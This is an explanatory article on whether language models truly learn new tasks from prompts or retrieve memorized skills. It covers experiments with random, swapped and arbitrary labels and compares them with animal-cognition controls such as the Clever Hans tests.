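# Telling genuine in-context learning apart from retrieval of memorized skills

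## What are the two explanations of learning from a prompt?

In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from material in a language model's input, with no change to the model itself. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for each token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one), the probability that this token comes next. The program writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on a huge set of numbers called weights, which get their values in pretraining. In this long first phase, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text while an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Developers usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions, and then freeze the weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024)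 notes that a model in use therefore does not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense.

A prompt is the text given to a model. It may contain an instruction, a question or some demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their answers. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually continue with the French for the fourth. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Either the model learned something from the three examples, or the examples only narrowed down which of its existing skills to apply.

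### GPT-3 and the origin of the term

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Until then, researchers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put as many demonstrations in the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They compared this "few-shot" condition with a one-shot condition (a single demonstration) and a zero-shot condition (only an instruction).

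On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The demonstrations can hardly have taught it the trivia, since they answer other questions. Scores rose more steeply on word puzzles. Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in five ways and asked GPT-3 for the originals. With 100 demonstrations, it removed stray characters from between the letters 66.9% of the time and undid a rotation of the letters 38.6% of the time. It solved 40.2% of anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters in place, and 15.1% of those that kept only the first and last. It could not restore reversed words. With one demonstration the scores fell by half or more, and with none the model could rarely do any of the puzzles. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model really learns such tasks at test time, because similar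 text seemed unlikely to be in the training data, though they could not confirm that.

A score that rises with the number of demonstrations is weaker evidence of learning a new task than it seems, because the score would also rise if the demonstrations only made clear what the task was. Brown and colleagues knew this, and in a footnote they keep the term "in-context learning" neutral between learning a new task from scratch and recognizing a pattern from training.

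### Retrieval: the examples pick out a skill

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the examples in a prompt mainly help the model find the right task among those it can already do, rather than teach it a new one. They call this "task location". Their strongest example is translation. A few translated sentences are not enough to learn French from, so the model's weights must already encode the vocabulary and grammar.

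They tested whether the examples were needed by scoring French-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, ten examples in the format of Brown and colleagues scored 27.9. A bare prompt with no examples and a colon after each language's name scored 33.3, and adding ten examples to it raised the score to 33.4. This evidence is limited, because on the smaller version the bare prompt scored slightly lower than the ten examples (23.5 against 25.1), and Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 with 64 examples on what was probably the larger model. Examples can therefore help, but most of the ability was there without them.

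Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into mathematics. They start from the way documents hang together. A short biography typically runs from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model will predict the next word better if it can infer from the text so far that this is a biography. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of text a latent concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" calls for the same sort of inference, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account the prediction is an average over all the concepts in the training data:

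p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor in the integral is the probability of an answer if a given concept were the right one. The second is the concept's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the prompt, which determines how much the concept counts in the average. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

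Suppose training contained only two concepts, "state the nationality" and "state the occupation", in equal proportion, and each demonstration is ten times as probable under the nationality concept. One demonstration makes the odds 10 to 1 in favor of nationality, and two make them 100 to 1. Answers such as "a physicist" then get about 1% of the weight in the model's averaged prediction. The model has in effect selected a task without a separate selection step and without learning a new skill.

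Xie and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this works even though prompts are unusual text (a biography would rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). As demonstrations accumulate, the prediction converges on the best possible one, provided the prompt's concept differs enough from the alternatives. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family behind the training data. The retrieval view depends on this assumption, because a concept with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains.

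They tested this with small models trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five other, randomly generated concepts. Five concepts is very few, though, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, cite regression experiments in which models trained on a large set of problems also solved new ones.

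### Learning: the examples supply a rule

The rival explanation is that the model uses the demonstrations to work out a rule or mapping that it did not learn in training. It could do this even though its weights are frozen. A spreadsheet function that fits a line to a set of points never changes, yet it returns a new line for each new set. Pretraining might likewise have produced a general procedure that fits a rule to the examples it is given.

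Whether to call that learning depends partly on the definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses the standard definition from computational learning theory. Under it, a learner is anything that sees examples of a task and then keeps its error on new cases within a bound, even if those cases come from a different distribution. The definition doesn't specify where the learner stores what it learns, so a model with a prompt can qualify. Experiments are needed to determine how well real models meet the standard.

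Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) give a sharper criterion in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Under task retrieval, which they call task recognition, the prediction depends on the inputs and labels in the demonstrations, but not on which label goes with which input. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task. Under task learning, the prediction also depends on the pairing, because that is what the model has to learn.

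A model whose output depends on how the demonstrations pair inputs with answers may still not have learned a rule, because it can copy the answer from the demonstration most similar to the question. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying a similar example and following the rule give different answers. About a third of the 17 models gave the copied answer more often.

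### Three ways to label a film review

The two explanations come apart in a design from Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The prompt holds film reviews with labels, then a new review without one. In the normal case good reviews carry the label "positive" and bad ones "negative". Next the experimenters swap the two labels in every demonstration. Finally they put "bar" in place of "positive" and "foo" in place of "negative". Take a new review that is full of praise:

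| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer if the model only retrieves | Answer if the model learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | "positive" | "positive" |
| Swapped | "positive" | "negative" |
| "foo" and "bar" | a guess between the two | "bar" |

The normal case, which is how people ordinarily prompt a model, cannot tell the explanations apart. In the swapped case Wei and colleagues scored answers against the true labels, so obedience to the demonstrations shows up as a bad mark. A model that gets 80% in the normal case would fall to 20% if it followed the swap perfectly, while a pure retriever would stay near 80%. With "foo" and "bar" a pure retriever drops to chance, 50%, and a learner holds its score. (Wei and colleagues found that large models behaved more like the learner and small ones more like the retriever.)

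The changed cases separate the two explanations less cleanly than the table suggests. People often say the opposite of what they mean, and "give the opposite label" may itself be a skill from pretraining. If so, the swap is another concept the model could select under the Bayesian account. The made-up labels have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a model could use an old skill to recognize the new review as positive, find another positive review in the prompt, and return the label beside it. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, add that the reviews remain readable English, so the task stays easy to identify whatever the labels are. Pan and colleagues, who use abstract labels to measure task learning, concede in their limitations that the underlying mechanism might count as an advanced form of task recognition.

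### How new is the task?

Much of this disagreement is about how new a task must be before success at it counts as learning. Three grades are worth keeping apart:

- **New items in a known task.** A review written yesterday is new, but judging reviews is not.
- **A new mapping between known things.** Praise is familiar and so is the word "bar", but nothing in training linked them.
- **A new kind of task.** Training supplied neither the mapping nor a method for finding it.

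Brown and colleagues described a similar spectrum, from tasks whose demonstrations are just like those in the training data to skills learned "de novo". They placed translation near the training-data end and thought word scrambling and tasks with invented words were the most likely to be learned de novo. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses a different standard, reserving "true" in-context learning for tasks outside the training set. A vector defines each task in its setting, so a new vector gives a new mapping, but the problem still belongs to the family the model trained on.

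Success at one grade is weak evidence of success at the next. A model that labels new reviews correctly may be applying a fixed skill and ignoring the pairing in the demonstrations, so its success is no evidence that it can learn new mappings. Success with new mappings doesn't show that a model can learn new kinds of task either, but for a different reason, which an experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates. They trained small models on an artificial version of the review task, in which a linear rule sorted inputs into categories and each category had an arbitrary label that changed from prompt to prompt. The model trained on the widest range of labels could also use labels it had never met. When the linear rule was replaced with a quadratic one, the wide training no longer helped, even though the right label was almost always somewhere in the prompt. The model could learn new names for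 categories it already knew how to compute, but it failed when the categories themselves changed. These were small models with narrow training, so the result does not settle what a large model would do. It does show that success with labels like "foo" and "bar" is not a safe basis for inferring that a model can learn new kinds of task.

The top grade is also the hardest to define, since a new task can be made up of familiar parts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues within the Bayesian framework that a model cannot directly select a task that had zero probability in pretraining, but may still carry it out as a chain of subtasks that had nonzero probability. A sceptic can call this repeated retrieval, while a defender can reply that putting known pieces together in a new order is a large part of what people mean by learning. Brown and colleagues remark that it is unclear what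 even humans learn from scratch.

### Why one answer can involve both

Both explanations can apply to the same answer. Pan and colleagues hold that recognition and learning take effect together when the labels are correct. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model can use its weights to judge that a review is favorable, but it can learn only from the prompt that favorable reviews are labeled "bar". *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) makes the same distinction between the kind of task (names go with sports) and the particular pairing (Tim goes with tennis), and reports that the two behave differently when researchers transplant internal activity from one prompt to another. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different components of the same model.

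The same mixture appears in longer prompts. *CL-bench* (2026) has models work from material such as a fictional legal system. The model gets the new laws from the prompt but already has the ability to reason about laws. When a model succeeds, it is therefore useful to ask which part of the success came from the prompt.

### What depends on the answer

If models only retrieve skills they memorized in training, the training data limits what any prompt can bring out, and a developer who knew the data well enough could in principle list a model's abilities in advance. But if models also learn from prompts, a user can teach a model a skill that training left out, including a dangerous one, and an inventory of the data will miss it. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) raises a related safety concern, that larger models may acquire hazardous abilities nobody predicted. Its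 experiments suggest a position between the two explanations. Models could continue patterns made of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorized, but did worse when the tokens were rare.

The answer also affects how to interpret a test score. A high score that comes from a stored skill is good evidence that the model will solve similar problems, but poor evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar rule. A score can mislead even about closely related tasks. Across nine formal tasks and four models from 2023 and 2024, de Wynter found that average accuracy differed by as much as 31% between such tasks.

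## How do animal researchers rule out simpler explanations?

Animal researchers have faced a similar problem for more than a century. An animal does something that seems to require counting, reasoning or understanding a rule, and a critic suggests a simpler explanation. Such an explanation is a deflationary hypothesis, meaning that it credits the subject with less ability than its success seems to show. Task retrieval is a deflationary hypothesis about in-context learning. Animals can't describe how they solved a task, so researchers had to find situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior.

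### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could count, add, read and recognize musical notes. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that showed otherwise.

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans had to tap out numbers printed on cards, and on some trials nobody present could see the card. Hans was right on 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and on 8% of 49 when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the sum.

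Hans therefore could not add, but these tests did not show how he had seemed to. Von Osten thought the horse could hear questions that people only spoke in their heads. Pfungst suspected sight, and fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right on 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst separated out another 11 trials because he couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked. This mattered because in an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72% of them right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight. Counted that way, Hans would have scored about 53% "unseen", and he would have seemed not to need to see the questioner.

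Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. A questioner who had just set a problem leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. But people might have moved their heads because the horse had stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues timed both movements with stopwatches, but the results for von Osten himself were messy. Pfungst settled the question by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

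The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner. Getting wrong answers on demand showed that the head movements were enough to control his answers, whatever the question. Hans had learned to respond reliably to those movements, not to do arithmetic.

Like the hidden cards, the swapped labels in the film-review test change the one thing that should matter if the impressive explanation is right. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains that too many animal studies still get through peer review without proper controls for cueing. He had just reviewed one in which the same person set up each trial, presented it, watched the animal choose and recorded the result.

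### Testing a rule on new items

Hiding the questioner does not help if the suspected shortcut is memory. Most of the work on this problem uses a task called matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample, say a red light, and then two choices, one red and one green. It gets food for choosing the one that matches. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe three ways to succeed:

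- With two colors and two positions there are only four possible displays, so the animal can memorize which side to choose for each.
- It can learn two separate habits: after red choose red, after green choose green.
- It can learn the general rule, which is to choose whatever matches.

Different strategies can produce the same score in training, and even apes may memorize responses instead of learning a rule. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, describe a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees scored above 90% on a matching task. Extra control conditions showed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate responses to particular displays instead of the matching rule.

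A novel-stimulus transfer test replaces the training items with ones the animal has never seen. An animal that has learned the rule should apply it at once, while one that has memorized displays or formed separate habits has to start again. In one experiment, infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct, and they stayed at that level over their first 24 trials with new items. Most results are less clear. Colombo and Scarf think most researchers would credit an animal with the rule if it needed 500 trials to learn the first pair of items and 50 to learn the second, but they leave open what to conclude if the second pair took 100.

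The test also depends on the animal not treating the new items as similar to the training items. In a well-known experiment, pigeons trained to match red and green did reasonably well when they first had to match yellow and blue. Colombo and Scarf point out that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. A bird with the habit "after red, choose red" would then pick yellow after yellow without any general rule about matching. Psychologists call this spread of a learned response to similar things stimulus generalization. Researchers usually guard against it by choosing test items that have nothing in common with the training items, for example by testing with colors after training with shapes.

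Pigeons also transferred from shapes to colors. Thomas Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1985) Revisited*, considers this result more convincing. Colombo and Scarf are less convinced, because pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly. The birds may have learned the new task fast rather than applied a rule they already had.

First-trial scoring deals with that worry. The experimenter counts only the first trial with each new item, before the animal has received any reward for choosing it. Success on later trials could come from the old rule or from new learning, and the score doesn't distinguish them. One trial per item gives very little data, so researchers use many new items and show each one once. (The second trial is the more informative one when the ability in question is fast learning itself, as in Harry Harlow's work on learning sets, in which monkeys got better at new problems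 with practice.)

Unfortunately, the first trial is also when fear of novelty lowers accuracy the most. Zentall notes that pigeons tend to be wary of new things and that their accuracy usually drops at first when new items appear, so a bird could know the rule and still fail. He describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using only familiar colors in unfamiliar combinations. The pigeons learned with four colors, and some of them got food for choosing the color that did *not* match the sample. For each sample, the non-matching choice was always the same color. If a bird in this group had learned only "after red, choose blue", replacing the blue with a different familiar color should have ruined its performance. Accuracy fell only a little after that change, but it fell sharply when the experimenters replaced the matching color, which the bird was supposed to avoid. The pigeons had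 apparently been finding the match and then choosing the other color.

Zentall concludes that sameness matters to pigeons. That seems right up to a point, but four separate habits, such as "after red, avoid red", would produce the same pattern. The experiment rules out one simpler explanation but leaves another open, as is normal in this field.

### Rico and the unfamiliar toy

In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) reported that Rico, a border collie, knew the names of over 200 items, and claimed that he could learn a new name from a single exposure, as children do. His case is useful because a simpler explanation remained possible even though the experimenters had controlled for the Clever Hans problem.

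Science News' *A Fetching Lexicon* describes the procedure. Rico waited with his owner in one room while an experimenter laid out ten of his toys in another. The owner then named a toy, and Rico had to fetch it from the other room, where he could see nobody. He brought the right one 37 times out of 40. Next, the experimenter put a toy Rico had never seen among seven familiar ones, and the owner asked for it with a word Rico had never heard. He brought the new toy in 7 of 10 trials. Random choice among eight toys would succeed about once in ten trials, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

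Kaminski and colleagues concluded that Rico was reasoning by exclusion, inferring that the strange word named the eighth toy because he knew the names of the other seven. Markman and Abelev (2004) doubted this in *Word learning in dogs?*. Their main concern, as Rico's experimenters summarize it in *A pluralistic account of word learning* (2004), was that the dog might just like new toys. Pilley and Reid (2010), who later studied a border collie named Chaser, restate the objection as the lack of a baseline for how often Rico would bring a new toy when nobody had said a strange word. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much the word affected his choice.

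A weaker form of this hypothesis is harder to rule out. Perhaps Rico obeyed familiar words and, when he heard a word he didn't know, fetched whatever interested him most. He would then leave the new toy alone when he heard a familiar name and bring it when he heard a strange one. An unfamiliar word could therefore send him to the right toy without teaching him anything. On the retrieval view, demonstrations in a prompt work in roughly the same way.

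Markman and Abelev also pointed out that Rico got a reward after fetching the new toy. The reward could have taught him to associate the word with the toy, so any later memory of the name might have come from ordinary reinforcement.

There was little evidence that the dog Rico remembered the names of new toys. In a test a month later, he had to find a toy that had been new the first time among four familiar toys and four he had never seen. He succeeded in 3 of 6 trials. If he ruled out the familiar toys and guessed among the other five, he would do at least that well about 10% of the time. A better test of memory would have the dog choose between two equally new toys that have both been named. Another dog, Bailey, repeatedly failed a two-choice test meant to check whether it had attached the names to the toys. This doesn't prove that Rico lacked the ability, because he never took that test.

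### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

Researchers often have to explain behavior before a decisive test exists. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for this in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Rane and colleagues recommend the canon to AI researchers as a protection against anthropomorphism. Applied to in-context learning, it would presumably make retrieval the default explanation and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model is learning.

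Critics of Morgan's canon accept that simpler explanations deserve attention, but object to accepting them without a test. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes warns against both failing to consider associative learning and assuming that an associative explanation is better than a cognitive one. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, has argued that parsimony can favor a cognitive explanation. If two closely related species behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that each has its own. This argument doesn't help with language models, which share no ancestor with us. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people often compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought, and so demand something of animals that humans don't reliably do either.

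It is also not obvious what "lower" means. Each of the chimpanzees' 17 memorized responses was simple, but it is unclear whether all 17 together were simpler than a single rule. The same question arises for language models. Explaining a model's performance by retrieval may require a vast store of particular skills, while explaining it by in-context learning may require a single procedure for fitting rules to examples. I doubt we can choose between these explanations by asking which is simpler.

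The pigeon studies provide the best evidence that under-attribution happens in practice. For years the standard view was that pigeons memorize displays and cannot learn a general matching rule. Then, as Colombo and Scarf recount, researchers varied how often the bird had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed to transfer to new items, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times transferred well. Another team required 20 pecks and still saw no transfer until it trained birds on three items instead of two. That raised the number of possible displays from 4 to 12, which probably made memorizing them unattractive. With both changes, the pigeons did about as well as monkeys. They had been able to learn the rule all along, but the early experiments gave them little reason to use it. Later researchers measured set-size functions, which are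 curves relating transfer to the number of training items.

Explaining away failures is also risky, because researchers can always blame a failure on some detail of the procedure. The psychologist Euan Macphail, who argued that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent, conceded that there is no finite list of details to check. Such an explanation should therefore be tested like any other hypothesis. The pecking explanation passed its test, because changing the number of pecks changed the result.

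### Applying these methods to AI

Several groups have proposed that AI researchers borrow from this tradition. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give equal weight to both errors. Their example of over-attribution is image recognition. Neural networks can identify objects very accurately, but changes that no human would notice can make that accuracy collapse, apparently because the networks rely on superficial features such as texture. Their example of under-attribution is a test in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward after an experimenter moved it in a container. The container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects.

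*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists related proposals, including Michael Frank's suggestion to use methods from research on children. A reasonable objection to all of them is that language models depend so heavily on language that methods designed for speechless animals may not reveal much. Rane and colleagues respond with a case study.

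Their subject is transitive inference: if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Researchers test it in animals without words. As Drake University's *relational learning* page explains, an animal learns a series of pairs in which it gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Then it faces B and D together for the first time. Choosing A over E would prove little, because A always brought a reward and E never did. B and D each brought a reward in one pair and none in the other, so a preference for B suggests that the animal has put the items in order. (Whether reward history alone could produce this preference is an old dispute. The Drake researchers say that it cannot fully explain their results.)

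Rane and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, the prompt gave the order of seven items as a chain of pairs, using either the word "bigger" or the symbol ">", and the model had to compare items from anywhere in the chain. The items were animal names in their true order of size, animal names in reverse order, or random strings of characters. In the second experiment the prompt contained no "bigger" and no ">". The model chose between two unrelated words and received "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback, just as an animal receives food. It saw six neighboring pairs ten times each, and then faced new pairs from the middle of the series. The submitted version of the paper gives these accuracies:

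| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal names in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animal names in reverse order | 78% |
| Unrelated words, learned from feedback | 40% |

Chance is 50%. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference.

The first three rows help show whether the model was retrieving stored knowledge. It had no knowledge of sizes for the random strings but still reached 92%, so it was mostly using the order in the prompt. The reversed animals were harder, presumably because the animal sizes it had learned in pretraining conflicted with the prompt. Both stored knowledge and the prompt were influencing the answers.

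The 40% is harder to interpret. The model learned each pair within three to five trials, so it could use the feedback. But nothing indicated that the words formed a series, so it may have learned six unrelated facts. A version that mentioned a hidden order would help show whether the model lacked the ability or had no reason to use it, as the extra pecks did for pigeons. Without such a version, the conclusion that the ability is missing seems too strong. It also concerns a single model that is now two years old.

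### What does not carry over

Language models are in some ways easier to test than animals. An animal remembers the last trial, gets tired and may become frightened. A researcher can give a model each test item in a fresh prompt, so earlier trials don't affect later ones. The researcher can also give identical copies of a model two prompts that differ by a single word, which isn't possible with dogs because no two have had the same experiences. But the copies don't count as separate subjects. A thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand trials with the dog Rico than trials with a thousand dogs, so a claim about language models in general requires tests on different models.

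Past experience is much harder to rule out for a language model than for an animal. Experimenters could be fairly sure that Rico had never seen a particular toy, and a laboratory pigeon's experience with colored lights is mostly recorded. A language model's pretraining data is enormous, and developers mostly do not disclose it, so a researcher who invents a test item usually can't check whether the data included something similar. Unlike an animal, a model may also have read descriptions of the experiment. It has very likely seen transitive inference many times, along with the right answers.

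Finally, the division of text into tokens affects which problems are hard for a model. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding 100,100,100 and 999,999. Common numbers such as "100" are single tokens, and the standard way of splitting long numbers can make sums like this difficult. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improves performance, so a model that fails at such a sum may still be able to add. GPT-3's failure to restore reversed words may have a similar cause, since a model does not directly receive the letters inside a token. Two strings that look unrelated to a person may also be close for the model, as yellow was close to red for the pigeons, and a test of transfer between them would then be easier than it looks.

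## Do models learn from the answers in the examples?

If a model learns a task from its demonstrations, wrong answers in them should hurt its performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct answers with random ones and found that the models did almost as well as before. Much of the later work on in-context learning responds to this result.

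### Random answers

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and ten were multiple-choice. To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They count 12 models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

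Random labels lowered the models' scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit it got from correct demonstrations. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

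Other changes lowered performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct method's score by 5 to 16 points, and no longer pairing texts with labels removed most or all of the benefit. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out, which is the information a model needs to find a task it has already learned.

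Min and colleagues took their findings to suggest that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, language models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. Only this strict sense corresponds to task learning. They concluded that models do learn if the term also covers adapting to a format and a set of answers.

### When wrong answers hurt

A small average can hide large effects. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one. They varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

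accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (share of labels that are correct)

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to the labels. It was about 0.31 across all the datasets, so on a two-label task random labels would lower the score by about 15 points and entirely wrong labels by about 31. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 (for a hate-speech dataset).

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of method, since the channel method is less sensitive to labels than the direct one, and partly from the choice of tasks. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task even with correct labels. When a model's accuracy is already close to chance, wrong labels can't lower it much, so the lack of a large drop is poor evidence of retrieval. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several of their models, used with the direct method, did no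 better than guessing on many datasets.

The hate-speech figure has its own problem because one label is much more common than the other in that dataset. Corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears, and models tend to repeat frequent labels. To control for this, Yoo and colleagues reran the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. The average slope fell but was still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other, so the pairing of texts and labels still mattered.

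Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's confidence. If the probability a model gives to the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, its accuracy stays the same, even though the labels in the examples have affected the model. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured these probabilities on nine datasets with LLaMa and Falcon models, using every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt, up to 140.

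Kossen and colleagues found that when a model could do a task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse. This happened on all nine datasets for LLaMa-2-70B, the most capable model they tested. On film reviews, its average log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label) fell by 0.51, which means the typical probability fell to about 60% of its former value. The drop was larger with more demonstrations and larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights.

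### New labels and swapped labels

Sensitivity to random labels shows that a model uses the pairing. It does not show that the model can learn a new one. Pan and colleagues tested for that by comparing three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion weights:

| Labels in the demonstrations | What the score is meant to measure | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more demonstrations |
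|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning together | Improves | Improves |
| Random | Recognition only | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Abstract, such as 0 and 1 | Learning only | Improves | Improves in large models, hardly at all in small ones |

Models associate "0" with negative, so even abstract labels can carry meaning. Pan and colleagues therefore reassigned the numbers to the classes for every prompt. Even the smallest models could recognize the task, scoring 5 to 10 points above chance with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. Learning from the labels required larger models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

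The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that they competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning.

Swapped labels are a harder test than abstract ones because the model has to act against what the words mean. When Wei and colleagues swapped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the swap perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the swap most of the time. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance. Yet the largest of them had learned to use arbitrary numbers as labels in tests by Pan and colleagues, so a model can evidently learn a new mapping and still be unable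 to override a familiar one.

Instruction training matters as well as size. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had further training on instructions. The instruction-trained versions were better at learning from examples labeled "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but worse at following swapped labels. When the labels were swapped, PaLM's accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-trained models never fell clearly below chance.

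*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels made models follow swapped labels again, although none of that training used swapped labels. A model that fails the swap test may therefore be able to follow swaps but have a strong tendency to use familiar words in their usual sense. The pigeons that began to match new colors only after researchers made them peck more often are a similar case.

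Following swapped labels isn't always desirable, either. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families and again found that larger models followed the swapped labels more, which it describes as being more easily affected by noise. If the odd labels in a prompt are mistakes, the smaller model gives better answers because it follows them less.

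### Messages that no model had read

All these tests use public datasets, which a model may have seen in training. Kossen and colleagues built a dataset that the model could not have seen. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and removed 42 unhelpful ones, such as links and meeting notes. That left 58 by one author and 51 by the other. They showed the model some of these messages in random order, labeled by author, and it had to predict who wrote the next one. Most messages were short (the median was 68 characters), and some were as uninformative as "No problem!"

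Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing. Among the LLaMa-2 models, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with model size. Pretraining may have taught the models that writers have different styles, but they had to learn from the labeled messages which of these two people writes in which way.

This is strong evidence that models learn a new mapping from a prompt, but weaker evidence that they learned each message writer's style. People often send several messages in a row about the same thing, and Kossen and colleagues counted each one as a separate item, so a model could do fairly well by finding a labeled message on the same subject and copying its label. Testing on messages from a different month would make this shortcut much less useful. The kind of task was also familiar, since identifying authors is an established problem with a large literature.

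### Do old preferences wear off?

An ideal learner would eventually follow the prompt, no matter how strongly its training favored a different answer. Kossen and colleagues tested this with swapped labels too, and here counted an answer as correct if it followed the swap. Large models scored well above chance. Some small ones also shifted toward the swap, which contradicts the claim by Wei and colleagues that small models don't change their predictions. But the models stayed less certain than they were with normal labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. When the labels were "A" and "B", by contrast, the models learned either assignment equally easily.

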